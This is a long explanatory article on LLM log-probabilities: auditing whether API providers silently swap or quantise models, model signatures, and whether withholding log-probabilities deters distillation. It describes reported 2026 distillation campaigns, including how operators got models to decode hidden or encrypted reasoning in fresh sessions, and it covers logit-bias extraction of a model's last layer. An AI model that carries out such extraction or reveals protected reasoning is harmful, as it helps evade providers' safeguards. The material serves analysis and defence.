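Because log-probabilities leak information about a model, they also let customers check whether a service is running the model they pay for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could quietly cut costs by replacing a large model with a smaller one, sending only some requests to the smaller one, or quantising the model (storing its weights at lower precision). Other changes are accidental or unauthorised. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system message. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

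A confidence threshold that a developer tuned for one version of a model may not work for the next. Scientists can't reproduce an experiment if the model has changed. They also often test open-weight models through hosting companies, and if a host serves a quantised copy without disclosing it, the original model could get an undeservedly low score. Regulators who assess a model once have to assume that the provider will keep serving it.

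### Tracking log-probabilities over time

Chauvin and colleagues' method, log-probability tracking, compares a service with its own earlier behaviour. Their program sends the letter "x", asks for a single token in reply and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. To allow for the noise between identical requests, it collects several responses in each of two periods and compares the averages:

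S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of distinct tokens across all the responses. If a response omits a token, the program uses the lowest log-probability in that response.

Suppose the averages for *Canberra*, *Sydney* and *Melbourne* were −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 last week and are −0.44, −1.35 and −2.33 this week. S is then 0.057. To see whether noise could explain this, the program pools the responses from both weeks, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If only 1% of the random splits give a value of at least 0.057, the p-value is 0.01.

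Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. The table compares log-probability tracking with two methods that use only text. The AUROC measures how well each method distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones, and the cost is for one round of requests per hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

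| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing, explained below | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two AUROCs overlap, so the overall scores don't clearly separate those methods. Tracking was better at detecting the smallest changes, reaching an AUROC of 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was missing. The algebra questions needed about one in 16 to be missing, and equality testing needed half. Tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and makes much smaller changes. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

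Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Nobody has confirmed most of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The threshold for reporting a change was 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, so random noise is an unlikely explanation. But the test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens'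 spelling changed, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

A provider can also make tracking more expensive by requiring longer replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface. At the same prices, 16 tokens per request would raise the annual cost to about $1.70, still far below the cost of the other two methods.

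### The output space as a signature

Tracking detects a change but doesn't identify the model. To identify it, Finlayson and colleagues use the low-dimensional space that contains all of a model's outputs. In the earlier three-token example, the difference in log-probability between *Canberra* and *Melbourne* was always twice that between *Sydney* and *Melbourne*. If another model's last layer had weights of 2 for *Canberra*, 1.5 for *Sydney* and 0 for *Melbourne*, the ratio would be 4 to 3. A single output with differences of 2 and 1 could therefore come from the first model but not the second.

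Researchers tested this on Pythia 70M, whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They took one full output from the copy saved at step 120,000 and tried to reproduce it as a weighted sum of other outputs, using one model's outputs at a time. This worked only with outputs from the same copy, and failed even with the copies saved just before and after it. The test doesn't require knowing the prompt that produced the output.

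Comparing a service's output space at two times can also indicate what kind of update took place.

| Log-probabilities for a fixed prompt | Output space | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| Different | Changed in only a few dimensions | LoRA fine-tuning |
| Different | Different | Full fine-tuning |

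These interpretations follow from the structure of the network. Finlayson and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to recognise LoRA updates to later work. They also suggest using the signature to catch companies that sell access to a model whose licence forbids it. A match would be strong evidence that a company is doing this, but a mismatch would not rule this out, because the company could have changed the signature by fine-tuning the model slightly.

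### Signatures that are hard to forge

An outsider who has extracted a model's output space can make up log-probabilities that lie in it, so this signature is easy to forge. The ellipsoid described in the previous section is impractical to copy for a large model. Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipsoid as a signature on four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. They first forged the simpler signature by moving each model's outputs into the other models' output spaces. The outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to their own model's ellipsoid than to any other.

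They propose that providers could deposit their ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the reply's log-probabilities lay on the provider's ellipsoid. A dishonest user could still combine genuine outputs from different replies, but an inverter like those described earlier might expose the mismatch by reconstructing the preceding text.

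A newer signature uses only the order of the tokens. In the three-token example with weights of 2, 1 and 0, the model can rank the cities as *Canberra*, *Sydney*, *Melbourne* or in reverse, but not in any of the other four orders. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that after one extra training step, a Pythia model could no longer produce any of the full rankings they tested from the original. They also proved that constructing a last layer that permits a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The proof doesn't rule out fast methods for typical cases, and it is unknown whether someone could forge individual rankings without reconstructing the layer.

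This signature could expose a fake leak of a closed model's weights if the published weights could not produce rankings that the model's API had returned. Full rankings also reveal an approximate copy of the model's last layer, but in tests on two models, lists short enough to prevent this could still identify the model. These lists are still far longer than those from most APIs that return log-probabilities, which include at most 20 tokens. A ranking from Olmo 3 8B had to include 2,481 tokens to rule out the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

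### Tests that use only text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare replies from a service with replies from a trusted copy of the model. Their test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If two replies from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average, but a reply from the service and one from the trusted copy match at only 15, the two models probably differ. They used 25 prompts with an average of ten replies each. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test's power (its chance of detecting a real difference) had a median of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. The test detected replacement by another model every time, except when both models were from the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

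"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints serving Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11 because their outputs differed from those of Meta's weights. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Incorrect sampling settings can also cause such differences, so a flag isn't proof that a provider swapped the model.

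Quantisation is harder to detect from text than these results might suggest. Cai and colleagues found that the same test detected 8-bit weights in smaller models less than 20% of the time. Classifiers trained to distinguish full-precision models' replies from quantised ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more sensitive text-only method for detecting changes over time. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. Suppose an update raises one of the tied logits by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probabilities move from 50% each to 50.25% and 49.75%, and detecting that would take about 160,000 samples. At temperature 0, the service could return either token before the update, depending on rounding, but always returns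 the same one afterwards. To find such prompts, the method sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies vary.

With five of these prompts and three samples of each, the method had an AUROC of 0.90 on small changes, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. At least one suitable prompt was found on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

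Such monitoring could help customers of services that don't return log-probabilities. Anthropic's didn't when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. Later that year, infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's replies went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. However, the method requires the first token the model generates, so it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

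A provider that sends only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score every reply with their own copy of the advertised model:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is its expected value and σₜ² is its variance. If a reply's expected total surprisal is 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and its actual total is 115, z is 3.5. An honest provider's choice of temperature or other settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the program first finds the temperature at which they centre on zero. It then counts the replies with z above 3 and compares that number with the counts from 16 to 19 honest configurations.

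| Text-only test | What it compares the service with | Requests per check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Replies from a trusted copy | 250 | Median power of 77% against quantisation and watermarks |
| Tied tokens | Its own earlier replies | 15 | AUROC of 0.90 for small changes |
| API-TAIL | Probabilities from a local copy | 200 | Median power of 99% when another model writes 10% of replies |

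API-TAIL raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. Model equality testing, recalibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tested on. But API-TAIL almost never detected one deployment of the advertised model's previous release when replies were long. It also usually flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system message.

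API-TAIL needs only text from the service, but it relies on log-probabilities from the auditor's copy of the model. When Mei and colleagues restricted those log-probabilities to the top 20 tokens, statistical power in one test with long replies fell from 69% to 8%. An outsider therefore can't use the method on a closed model. For closed models, the method based on tied tokens can detect a change, but it can't show that the service was originally running the advertised model.

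### Could a provider return false log-probabilities?

A provider could evade log-probability tracking by storing the genuine model's response to the prompt "x" and returning it after changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that storing responses to every possible prompt would take too much memory, so auditors could switch to longer, unpredictable prompts, though these cost more. Cai and colleagues describe a more flexible way to evade audits, in which the provider recognises likely audits and sends only those to the genuine model. Auditors can make this harder by using prompts that look like ordinary requests.

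A provider could also have a cheap model write each reply and the genuine model score it. Scoring a finished reply takes one pass, so this could save money. But the reported probabilities would no longer match how often words appear in the replies. If the interface reports 0.665 for *Canberra* and the cheap model writes it half the time, about 50 of 100 replies at temperature 1 would contain it instead of 66 or 67, a gap of 3.5 standard errors. The provider could avoid this mismatch by reporting the cheap model's log-probabilities. An auditor could detect that for an open-weight model by comparing them with those from a genuine copy, but nobody outside the company could make this comparison for a closed model.

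Signatures don't solve this problem, because they protect against forgers who lack the weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model has that model's last layer, so it could adjust a substitute's outputs to fit the signature. The maker of a closed model also has its last layer and could do the same.

Stronger checks require the provider's cooperation. *DiFR* (2025) proposes that the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, so that a trusted copy of the model should choose nearly the same tokens as the API. The method detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can certify which model it is running. Such hardware could also work for closed models, but the provider would have to install it.

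## Does withholding log-probabilities prevent copying?

A provider that hides log-probabilities gives up the benefits described so far, and the main thing it could gain in return is protection against copying. Extraction of the last layer is a weak reason for restriction, because nobody has shown how to get from that layer to a working model. Distillation is a stronger reason, because a student model trained on a teacher's outputs can compete with the teacher. The case for restriction then has three premises:

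1. Log-probabilities make distillation cheaper.
2. Distillation by outsiders does serious harm.
3. Withholding log-probabilities removes the saving.

The deterrent effect of hiding log-probabilities depends on how much they reduce the cost of copying a model. If they reduced it by only a few per cent, hiding them would hardly deter anyone.

### Training on text and training on probabilities

Suppose the teacher gives *Canberra*, *Sydney* and *Melbourne* probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the student currently gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A copier who has only text trains the student to predict the token y that the teacher wrote, by minimising

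L_text = −log P_S(y)

where P_S is the student's probability. The loss is 0.69 if the teacher wrote *Canberra*, 1.20 for *Sydney* and 1.61 for *Melbourne*. A copier with the full distribution can minimise a different loss, which *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses:

L_full = −Σᵥ P_T(v) · log P_S(v)

Here P_T is the teacher's probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the example this loss is 0.90, and it is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

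The full loss is also the average of the three text losses, weighted by how often the teacher generates each city at temperature 1. Training on text therefore has the same target as training on probabilities, but each example is noisier. The noise is greatest where the teacher's probability is split between tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.5, its appearance in a single sample, counted as 1 or 0, has a standard deviation of 0.5. At a probability of 0.99, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the text already contains most of what the log-probability would add.

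A top-k list removes the noise for the listed tokens but leaves out the others. With a top-2 list, the copier might rescale the two probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269, which would train the student never to write *Melbourne*. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the student learns these inflated values even if the copier skips the rescaling, because the loss is lowest when the student gives the missing tokens no probability.

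Log-probabilities are also specific to the teacher's tokens. If *Canberra* is one token for the teacher but two for the student, the copier has to work out how to divide the teacher's value between them. Training on text avoids this problem because the text can be tokenized again for any student.

### How much the probabilities help

Anshumann and colleagues at Samsung Research used a 3-billion-parameter teacher to train student models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. The table shows each student's loss on web text, where lower is better.

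| What the student received at each position | Loss |
|---|---|
| The actual next token only | 2.81 |
| Top-12 list | 2.87 |
| Top-50 list | 2.80 |
| Top-20 list, with the missing probability assigned to the actual next token | 2.76 |
| Repeated samples from the teacher, about 2.4 different tokens on average | 2.77 |
| Repeated samples from the teacher, about 5 different tokens on average | 2.75 |
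| Full distribution | 2.75 |

Short lists used naively were worse than no teacher and made the students overconfident. A top-20 list, the longest that OpenAI's chat interface returns, closed about three quarters of the gap once the researchers corrected for the missing probability. A few sampled tokens did as well or better. The sampling method used only the number of times each token came up, so a customer who receives only text could in principle collect the same information.

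Collecting it would be awkward, though, because the customer would have to send the same passage again for every draw at every position. The number of draws would also exceed the number of different tokens, since likely tokens come up repeatedly. A top-20 list, by contrast, arrives with the reply at no extra cost. A copier with access only to text would more likely spend the money on replies to new prompts, which give only one sample per position but cover more material.

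The advantage of distillation over web text also depended on the amount of training. After 100 billion tokens, students trained on web text, on samples and on full distributions all had a loss of 2.48, although the distilled students still averaged 46.2 on benchmarks, compared with 45.0 for web text.

A copy can score better on benchmarks even when its loss gets worse. When Anshumann and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to teach a student with 3 billion parameters, top-12 lists raised the loss from 2.37 to 2.50 but also raised the average benchmark score from 55.6 to 56.6. Samples and full distributions both raised the score to 57.5. A copier who cares more about abilities than calibrated probabilities could therefore gain something even from short lists.

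Other studies compare full distributions with less complete ones during later training. *Typhoon-S* (2026), which adapts models to Thai, found that top-k lists did about as well as full distributions on mathematics but much worse on a test of Thai code-switching (mixing languages within a text). This is probably because useful tokens in a less common language are often too improbable to appear in the list. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) reports that a student trained on truncated distributions diverged from the teacher 104 times as much as one trained on exact distributions, and was still drifting when the other had converged.

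The last comparison used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a reply and the teacher scores it, so the student learns from its own mistakes. If the student writes *Sydney* with probability 0.5 and the teacher would write it with probability 0.245, the difference in log-probability is −0.71, and training makes the student less likely to write *Sydney*. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compared training on this single value with training on full distributions, using versions of the same model as teacher and student. Training on full distributions scored 84.1 and 60.0 on two measures, and training on single values scored 82.1 and 57.3.

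Both versions need the teacher model's probabilities for text that the student model generated. An outsider who can't get log-probabilities for text in a prompt would have to prompt the teacher to grade that text in writing instead.

These experiments support the premise that log-probabilities make distillation more efficient, but they don't measure how much efficiency a copier would lose if a provider withheld them. None compares a student trained on a teacher's replies with one trained on the same replies plus the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens at each position. Most either used the teacher's full distributions, which commercial interfaces rarely offer, or used human web text as the baseline.

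A copier saves more computation by using someone else's teacher model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that distillation takes more computation than ordinary training if the total includes training the teacher. An outside copier pays only for the teacher's outputs and doesn't have to train the teacher, whether those outputs are text or log-probabilities.

### What learning theory adds

Theoretical work appears to show a much larger advantage. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) studies a simple class of models in which each token selects a linear update to the hidden state. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every such model from samples of its text. But an algorithm that can request the logits after any chosen text can learn a close approximation in polynomial time, so the computation grows no faster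 than a fixed power of the model's width, the vocabulary size, the text length and the accuracy required.

The hard case is noisy parity. Suppose a model reads 100 binary digits and writes 1 with probability 0.9 if an odd number of certain secret positions contain a 1, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Random examples reveal very little, because no single position is correlated with the answer. But someone who can choose the inputs can flip one digit at a time, and if the probability of writing 1 switches between 0.9 and 0.1, that position is in the secret set. Finding the whole set takes 101 requests for log-probabilities, one for the original input and one for each flipped digit.

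A customer who sees only text can solve the same puzzle by flipping a digit and sampling the answer a few dozen times. The theorem compares passive samples with logits for chosen inputs, so it combines the advantage of seeing logits with that of choosing inputs. In this example, most of the advantage comes from choosing inputs, which any user can do if the interface accepts prompts. Log-probabilities would matter more if flipping a digit changed the probability by only one in a million, because sampling would then require an enormous number of replies.

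*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends the guarantee to any model whose logits, collected over many texts, approximately fit a low-rank pattern. Its authors consider this a reasonable description of modern language models. The result is a reason to take the risk of logit access seriously in the long run, but it isn't yet a practical way to copy a model, because a polynomial bound can still be huge. For example, if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the cube of its size is 10¹⁵.

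### What the 2026 campaigns took

Competitors have already distilled commercial models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

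Later campaigns were larger. The table lists five that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes. The periods differ, so a company with a higher total didn't necessarily have a higher rate of use.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What the company collected or requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Written reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
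| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning, and replies to its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning, and replies to its own customers' requests |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, grades, and cleaned-up training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replies to replayed user sessions, and judgements of quality |

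Everything in the last column is text. In each request, Alibaba included an instruction that made Claude write its reasoning between tags before answering, and it used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. In the earlier campaign, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. Log-probabilities could make such grades finer, as they do for the graders described earlier, but DeepSeek evidently considered the written grades worth collecting without them.

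The companies worked hardest to extract the reasoning that the service tried to hide. Anthropic's interface returned a coded reference in place of Claude's full reasoning. Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different extraction technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

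OpenAI found a similar method in use against its own models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to write it out in another. OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and by July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that this reasoning can contain information missing from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but, according to Johnson, published no technical evidence.

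Anthropic's interface returned no log-probabilities in March 2025. If that was still true in 2026, the campaigns against Claude show that text alone is enough to make distillation worthwhile. The campaigns don't show how much more the companies would have copied with log-probabilities, or how many fewer requests they would have needed. The effort the companies spent on hidden reasoning also doesn't prove that reasoning is worth more than log-probabilities, since log-probabilities would have been unavailable to them.

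Log-probabilities may still add little when the service hides the model's reasoning. The visible answer is then often nearly certain, as described earlier, so a copier would learn almost nothing from its log-probabilities about how the model reached it. Log-probabilities would be more useful if the service showed the reasoning, because they reveal the alternatives at the points where the reasoning could have gone another way.

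### Commercial loss and missing safeguards

A company that paid to train a model is harmed when a competitor obtains some of the result for the price of the requests, or less if the accounts use stolen cards. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens and concludes that distillation significantly shortened their development and reduced its cost. However, its list of sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which appeared months after the first versions of both, so the list is either wrong in places or refers to later updates.

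A company may be justified in protecting its product from this kind of commercial loss, but the loss doesn't necessarily harm the public. Customers of the copy may get a similar service at a lower price, though companies might invest less in new models if competitors could copy them cheaply.

Anthropic also argues that copying is a safety risk, because copies are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using a model to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and because governments could use the copies for military purposes or surveillance. The risk grows if the copier publishes the weights, because nobody can then withdraw them. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects.

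Safeguards plausibly transfer poorly, because a copier chooses which prompts to send, can delete refusals from the training data, and doesn't receive the separate programs that monitor the original service. But a copier can also add safeguards, so a distilled model is not necessarily unprotected. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and it presents the campaigns as support for the chip export controls it already favoured.

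None of these mechanisms depends on log-probabilities. Log-probabilities would increase the danger only if they transferred more ability than text does, or made distillation affordable for someone who couldn't otherwise attempt it. The second possibility matters more for small groups than for companies that can send 151 million requests. But a small group with harmful aims could download open-weight models, including those released by some of the accused companies. It would need distillation only for abilities that the open models lack.

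Restricting what a model will write can protect those abilities more directly. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable, but Anthropic reports that the model's cyber safeguards degraded the results. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they judged the safeguards weaker. Any one provider's restrictions therefore offer limited protection, since a copier can switch to another company's model.

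### What a copier can recover without log-probabilities

Even when an interface withholds log-probabilities, a user can recover logits from text alone if it still accepts logit biases, as described earlier. With the methods of Carlini and colleagues, this takes 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities are available, so a full distribution over 100,000 tokens needs 370,000 requests instead of 25,000. The text-only method was also less precise, recovering about 18 bits of each logit instead of 23.

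Returning fewer values doesn't prevent recovery either. Carlini and colleagues considered an interface that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. In the example, applying that bias to *Melbourne* shifts some of its probability to the other tokens, which raises the log-probability of *Canberra* from −0.41 to −0.35. An increase of that size means *Melbourne* had a probability of 0.09 before the bias. This method takes one request per token, though small errors in the returned values make it much less precise.

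Recovering distributions this way is practical for measuring a model's width, which takes a few thousand of them, but impractical for distillation. Recovering the full distributions for a 1,000-token reply would take 25 million requests even with top-5 log-probabilities, while getting the text takes one. The low-rank shortcut from Finlayson and colleagues would still take about 800,000. A practical copier would instead use the top-20 lists that come with ordinary replies, and hiding log-probabilities does remove those.

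Temperature and other sampling settings offer another way to estimate withheld log-probabilities, which Carlini and colleagues mention but did not test. A token whose logit is 10 below the top one appears about once for every 22,000 appearances of the top token at temperature 1, and about once for every 150 at temperature 2. The user can count tokens at temperature 2 and multiply the difference in log-frequency by 2 to estimate the difference at temperature 1. Rare tokens then take fewer samples to measure, but the multiplication doubles the error in each difference.

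Estimating the 0.665 probability of *Canberra* by plain sampling, with a standard error of 0.01, takes about 2,200 samples. But distillation doesn't need precise numbers at each position, because the errors tend to cancel over many examples. In Anshumann and colleagues' experiment, samples containing about five different tokens per position worked as well as the full distribution. Withholding log-probabilities therefore hides the exact values but removes only part of the saving they offer a copier, who can make up for them by collecting more text.

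It is unknown how much more text a copier needs without log-probabilities. If it needed five times as many replies, a campaign that would have taken 3 million exchanges would take 15 million, about the combined size of the first three campaigns against Claude. The companies behind those campaigns could still have distilled the model, but the extra requests could help a provider catch them. Anthropic lists massive volume concentrated on a few abilities among the signs of distillation, so a copier who needs fewer requests is harder to notice. Easier detection is probably the best argument for restricting log-probabilities, and it applies most to copiers with few accounts or little money.

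Carlini and colleagues left open whether their extraction attacks threaten developers more than distillation from ordinary access already does. They also expected that hiding logit information completely would be difficult, because customers want it and outsiders can infer it in other ways. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that their findings did not require providers to change their interfaces. They reasoned that full outputs only make known threats, such as model stealing, more efficient.

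That reasoning is incomplete, because providers fear more efficient copying, and Finlayson and colleagues did not measure how much their method would save a distiller. Still, the evidence since 2024 mostly supports their conclusion. Companies have run enormous campaigns to collect text from models, and sampled tokens can replace full distributions in training. A direct test would train two student models on the same set of a strong model's replies, one with the top-20 log-probabilities for each token and one without, and measure how many extra replies the second needs to match the first. A provider that has kept its models and a record of its customers' log-probability requests could run this test most easily.

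## What providers have withheld and who bears the cost

OpenAI once returned log-probabilities for any text a customer sent to GPT-3, but now returns none from its strongest models. Google's policy has varied, and Anthropic has not offered the feature. The table shows the main changes.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Ended prompt scoring on its newer models |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | Stopped logit biases from changing the returned log-probabilities |
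| 2024 | Google | Changed its interface in response to an extraction attack |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, without log-probabilities |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Released GPT-5 without log-probabilities |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, which returned some log-probabilities with reasoning switched off |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Astra without log-probabilities |
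| November 2026 | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol without log-probabilities |

The end of prompt scoring affected researchers more than businesses. Surprisal studies, membership tests and contamination tests all need log-probabilities for text the model didn't write. A classifier with a few common labels needs only the top-k list for the model's own reply, which OpenAI continued to provide.

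### The change of March 2024

In early 2024, a researcher was testing how much OpenAI's models could infer about an essay's author. The researcher's program sent a model the essay with a question, such as whether the author was male or female, and an instruction to reply with one of the options. It then read the log-probability of each option. A top-k list might have left one out, so the program used logit bias to push them all into the list.

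The spam classifier described earlier shows how this worked. After the message "N/A", the model gave "safe" a probability of 0.40 and "spam" 0.10, which was too low to appear in a list of three tokens. Adding 100 to the logits of both labels makes the probability of every other token negligible, so the list shows "safe" at 0.80 and "spam" at 0.20. The ratio between them is still 4 to 1, and the developer can use it in the correction for common words.

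In March 2024, OpenAI began returning log-probabilities calculated before the bias was applied. The same request would now return "safe", "This" and "There", but not "spam", even though the bias still forced the model to write one of the two labels. A user who relied on the same method dated the change to 3 March in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI emailed some customers but made no public announcement, and the researcher found out when the experiments stopped working.

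This change was fairly clearly a response to Carlini and colleagues, who had told the affected companies how to recover a model's last layer and reported that OpenAI and Google modified their interfaces as a result. The researcher was not convinced that the change was worthwhile, having heard of no attempt to steal weights that it would have stopped. That is weak evidence, because a company might not notice or disclose such an attempt. The researcher later partly accepted that reporting the flaw had been right, and mainly blamed OpenAI for not announcing the change.

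The damage to this project was limited because the options nearly always appeared among the top few tokens without any bias, so the researcher could rewrite the program and continue. That fix would not have worked for a project whose labels rarely reached the top-k list.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI's later restrictions followed its move to models that reason before answering. In another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user points out that no OpenAI reasoning model had returned log-probabilities since o1-preview. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, publishes sample replies from o1 and GPT-5 in which the log-probabilities field is empty.

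GPT-5.1 partly reversed this. Users found that it returned log-probabilities when they used its setting to turn reasoning off, although OpenAI had not announced this. Support was unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for up to five tokens per position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the sampled token's log-probability but gave a server error if the request asked for two or more candidates. Another user later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20 candidates, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

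These tests conflict with a June 2026 study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of predicting when an agent will click on the wrong part of a screen. The study treated logits as unavailable from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is too strong for GPT-5.4, because users had obtained some log-probabilities from it. But the feature worked only with reasoning off, and often failed even then, so it would have been a poor basis for a benchmark. Kumar and colleagues also wanted methods they could apply in the same way to all three companies' models.

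The evidence on Google is also mixed. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer who requested log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash received an error that the model did not support them. Yet Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the same model's numerical precision from its log-probabilities. Google serves Gemini through separate interfaces for developers and cloud customers, so availability may have depended on the interface or the date.

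### The position in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, developers who move to the company's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, must remove requests for log-probabilities, along with the temperature setting and top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. For the slightly older GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists log-probabilities as unsupported whenever reasoning is on, which implies that three GPT-6 models can still return them when it is off.

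| Model | Does it return log-probabilities? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, and reasoning can't be switched off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently yes, with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Probably not |
| Gemini 4 | Uncertain |

The entry for Claude Fable 5.2 is inferred from Anthropic's earlier models. Cai and colleagues found that Anthropic's interface returned no log-probabilities in March 2025, and more than a year later Kumar and colleagues treated them as unavailable from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The latest evidence for Gemini concerns Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google's record is too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion about Gemini 4.

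While withdrawing log-probabilities from its strongest models, OpenAI introduced another way to get a probability. Its Decisions API, released in beta on 6 October 2026, answers questions that have a fixed set of possible answers. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes three types of answer: the probability that a condition is true, a choice from the developer's list, and a rating on the developer's scale. In *Release*, Willison (2026) asked whether a photograph of pelicans contained any mammals and received a probability of 0.0.

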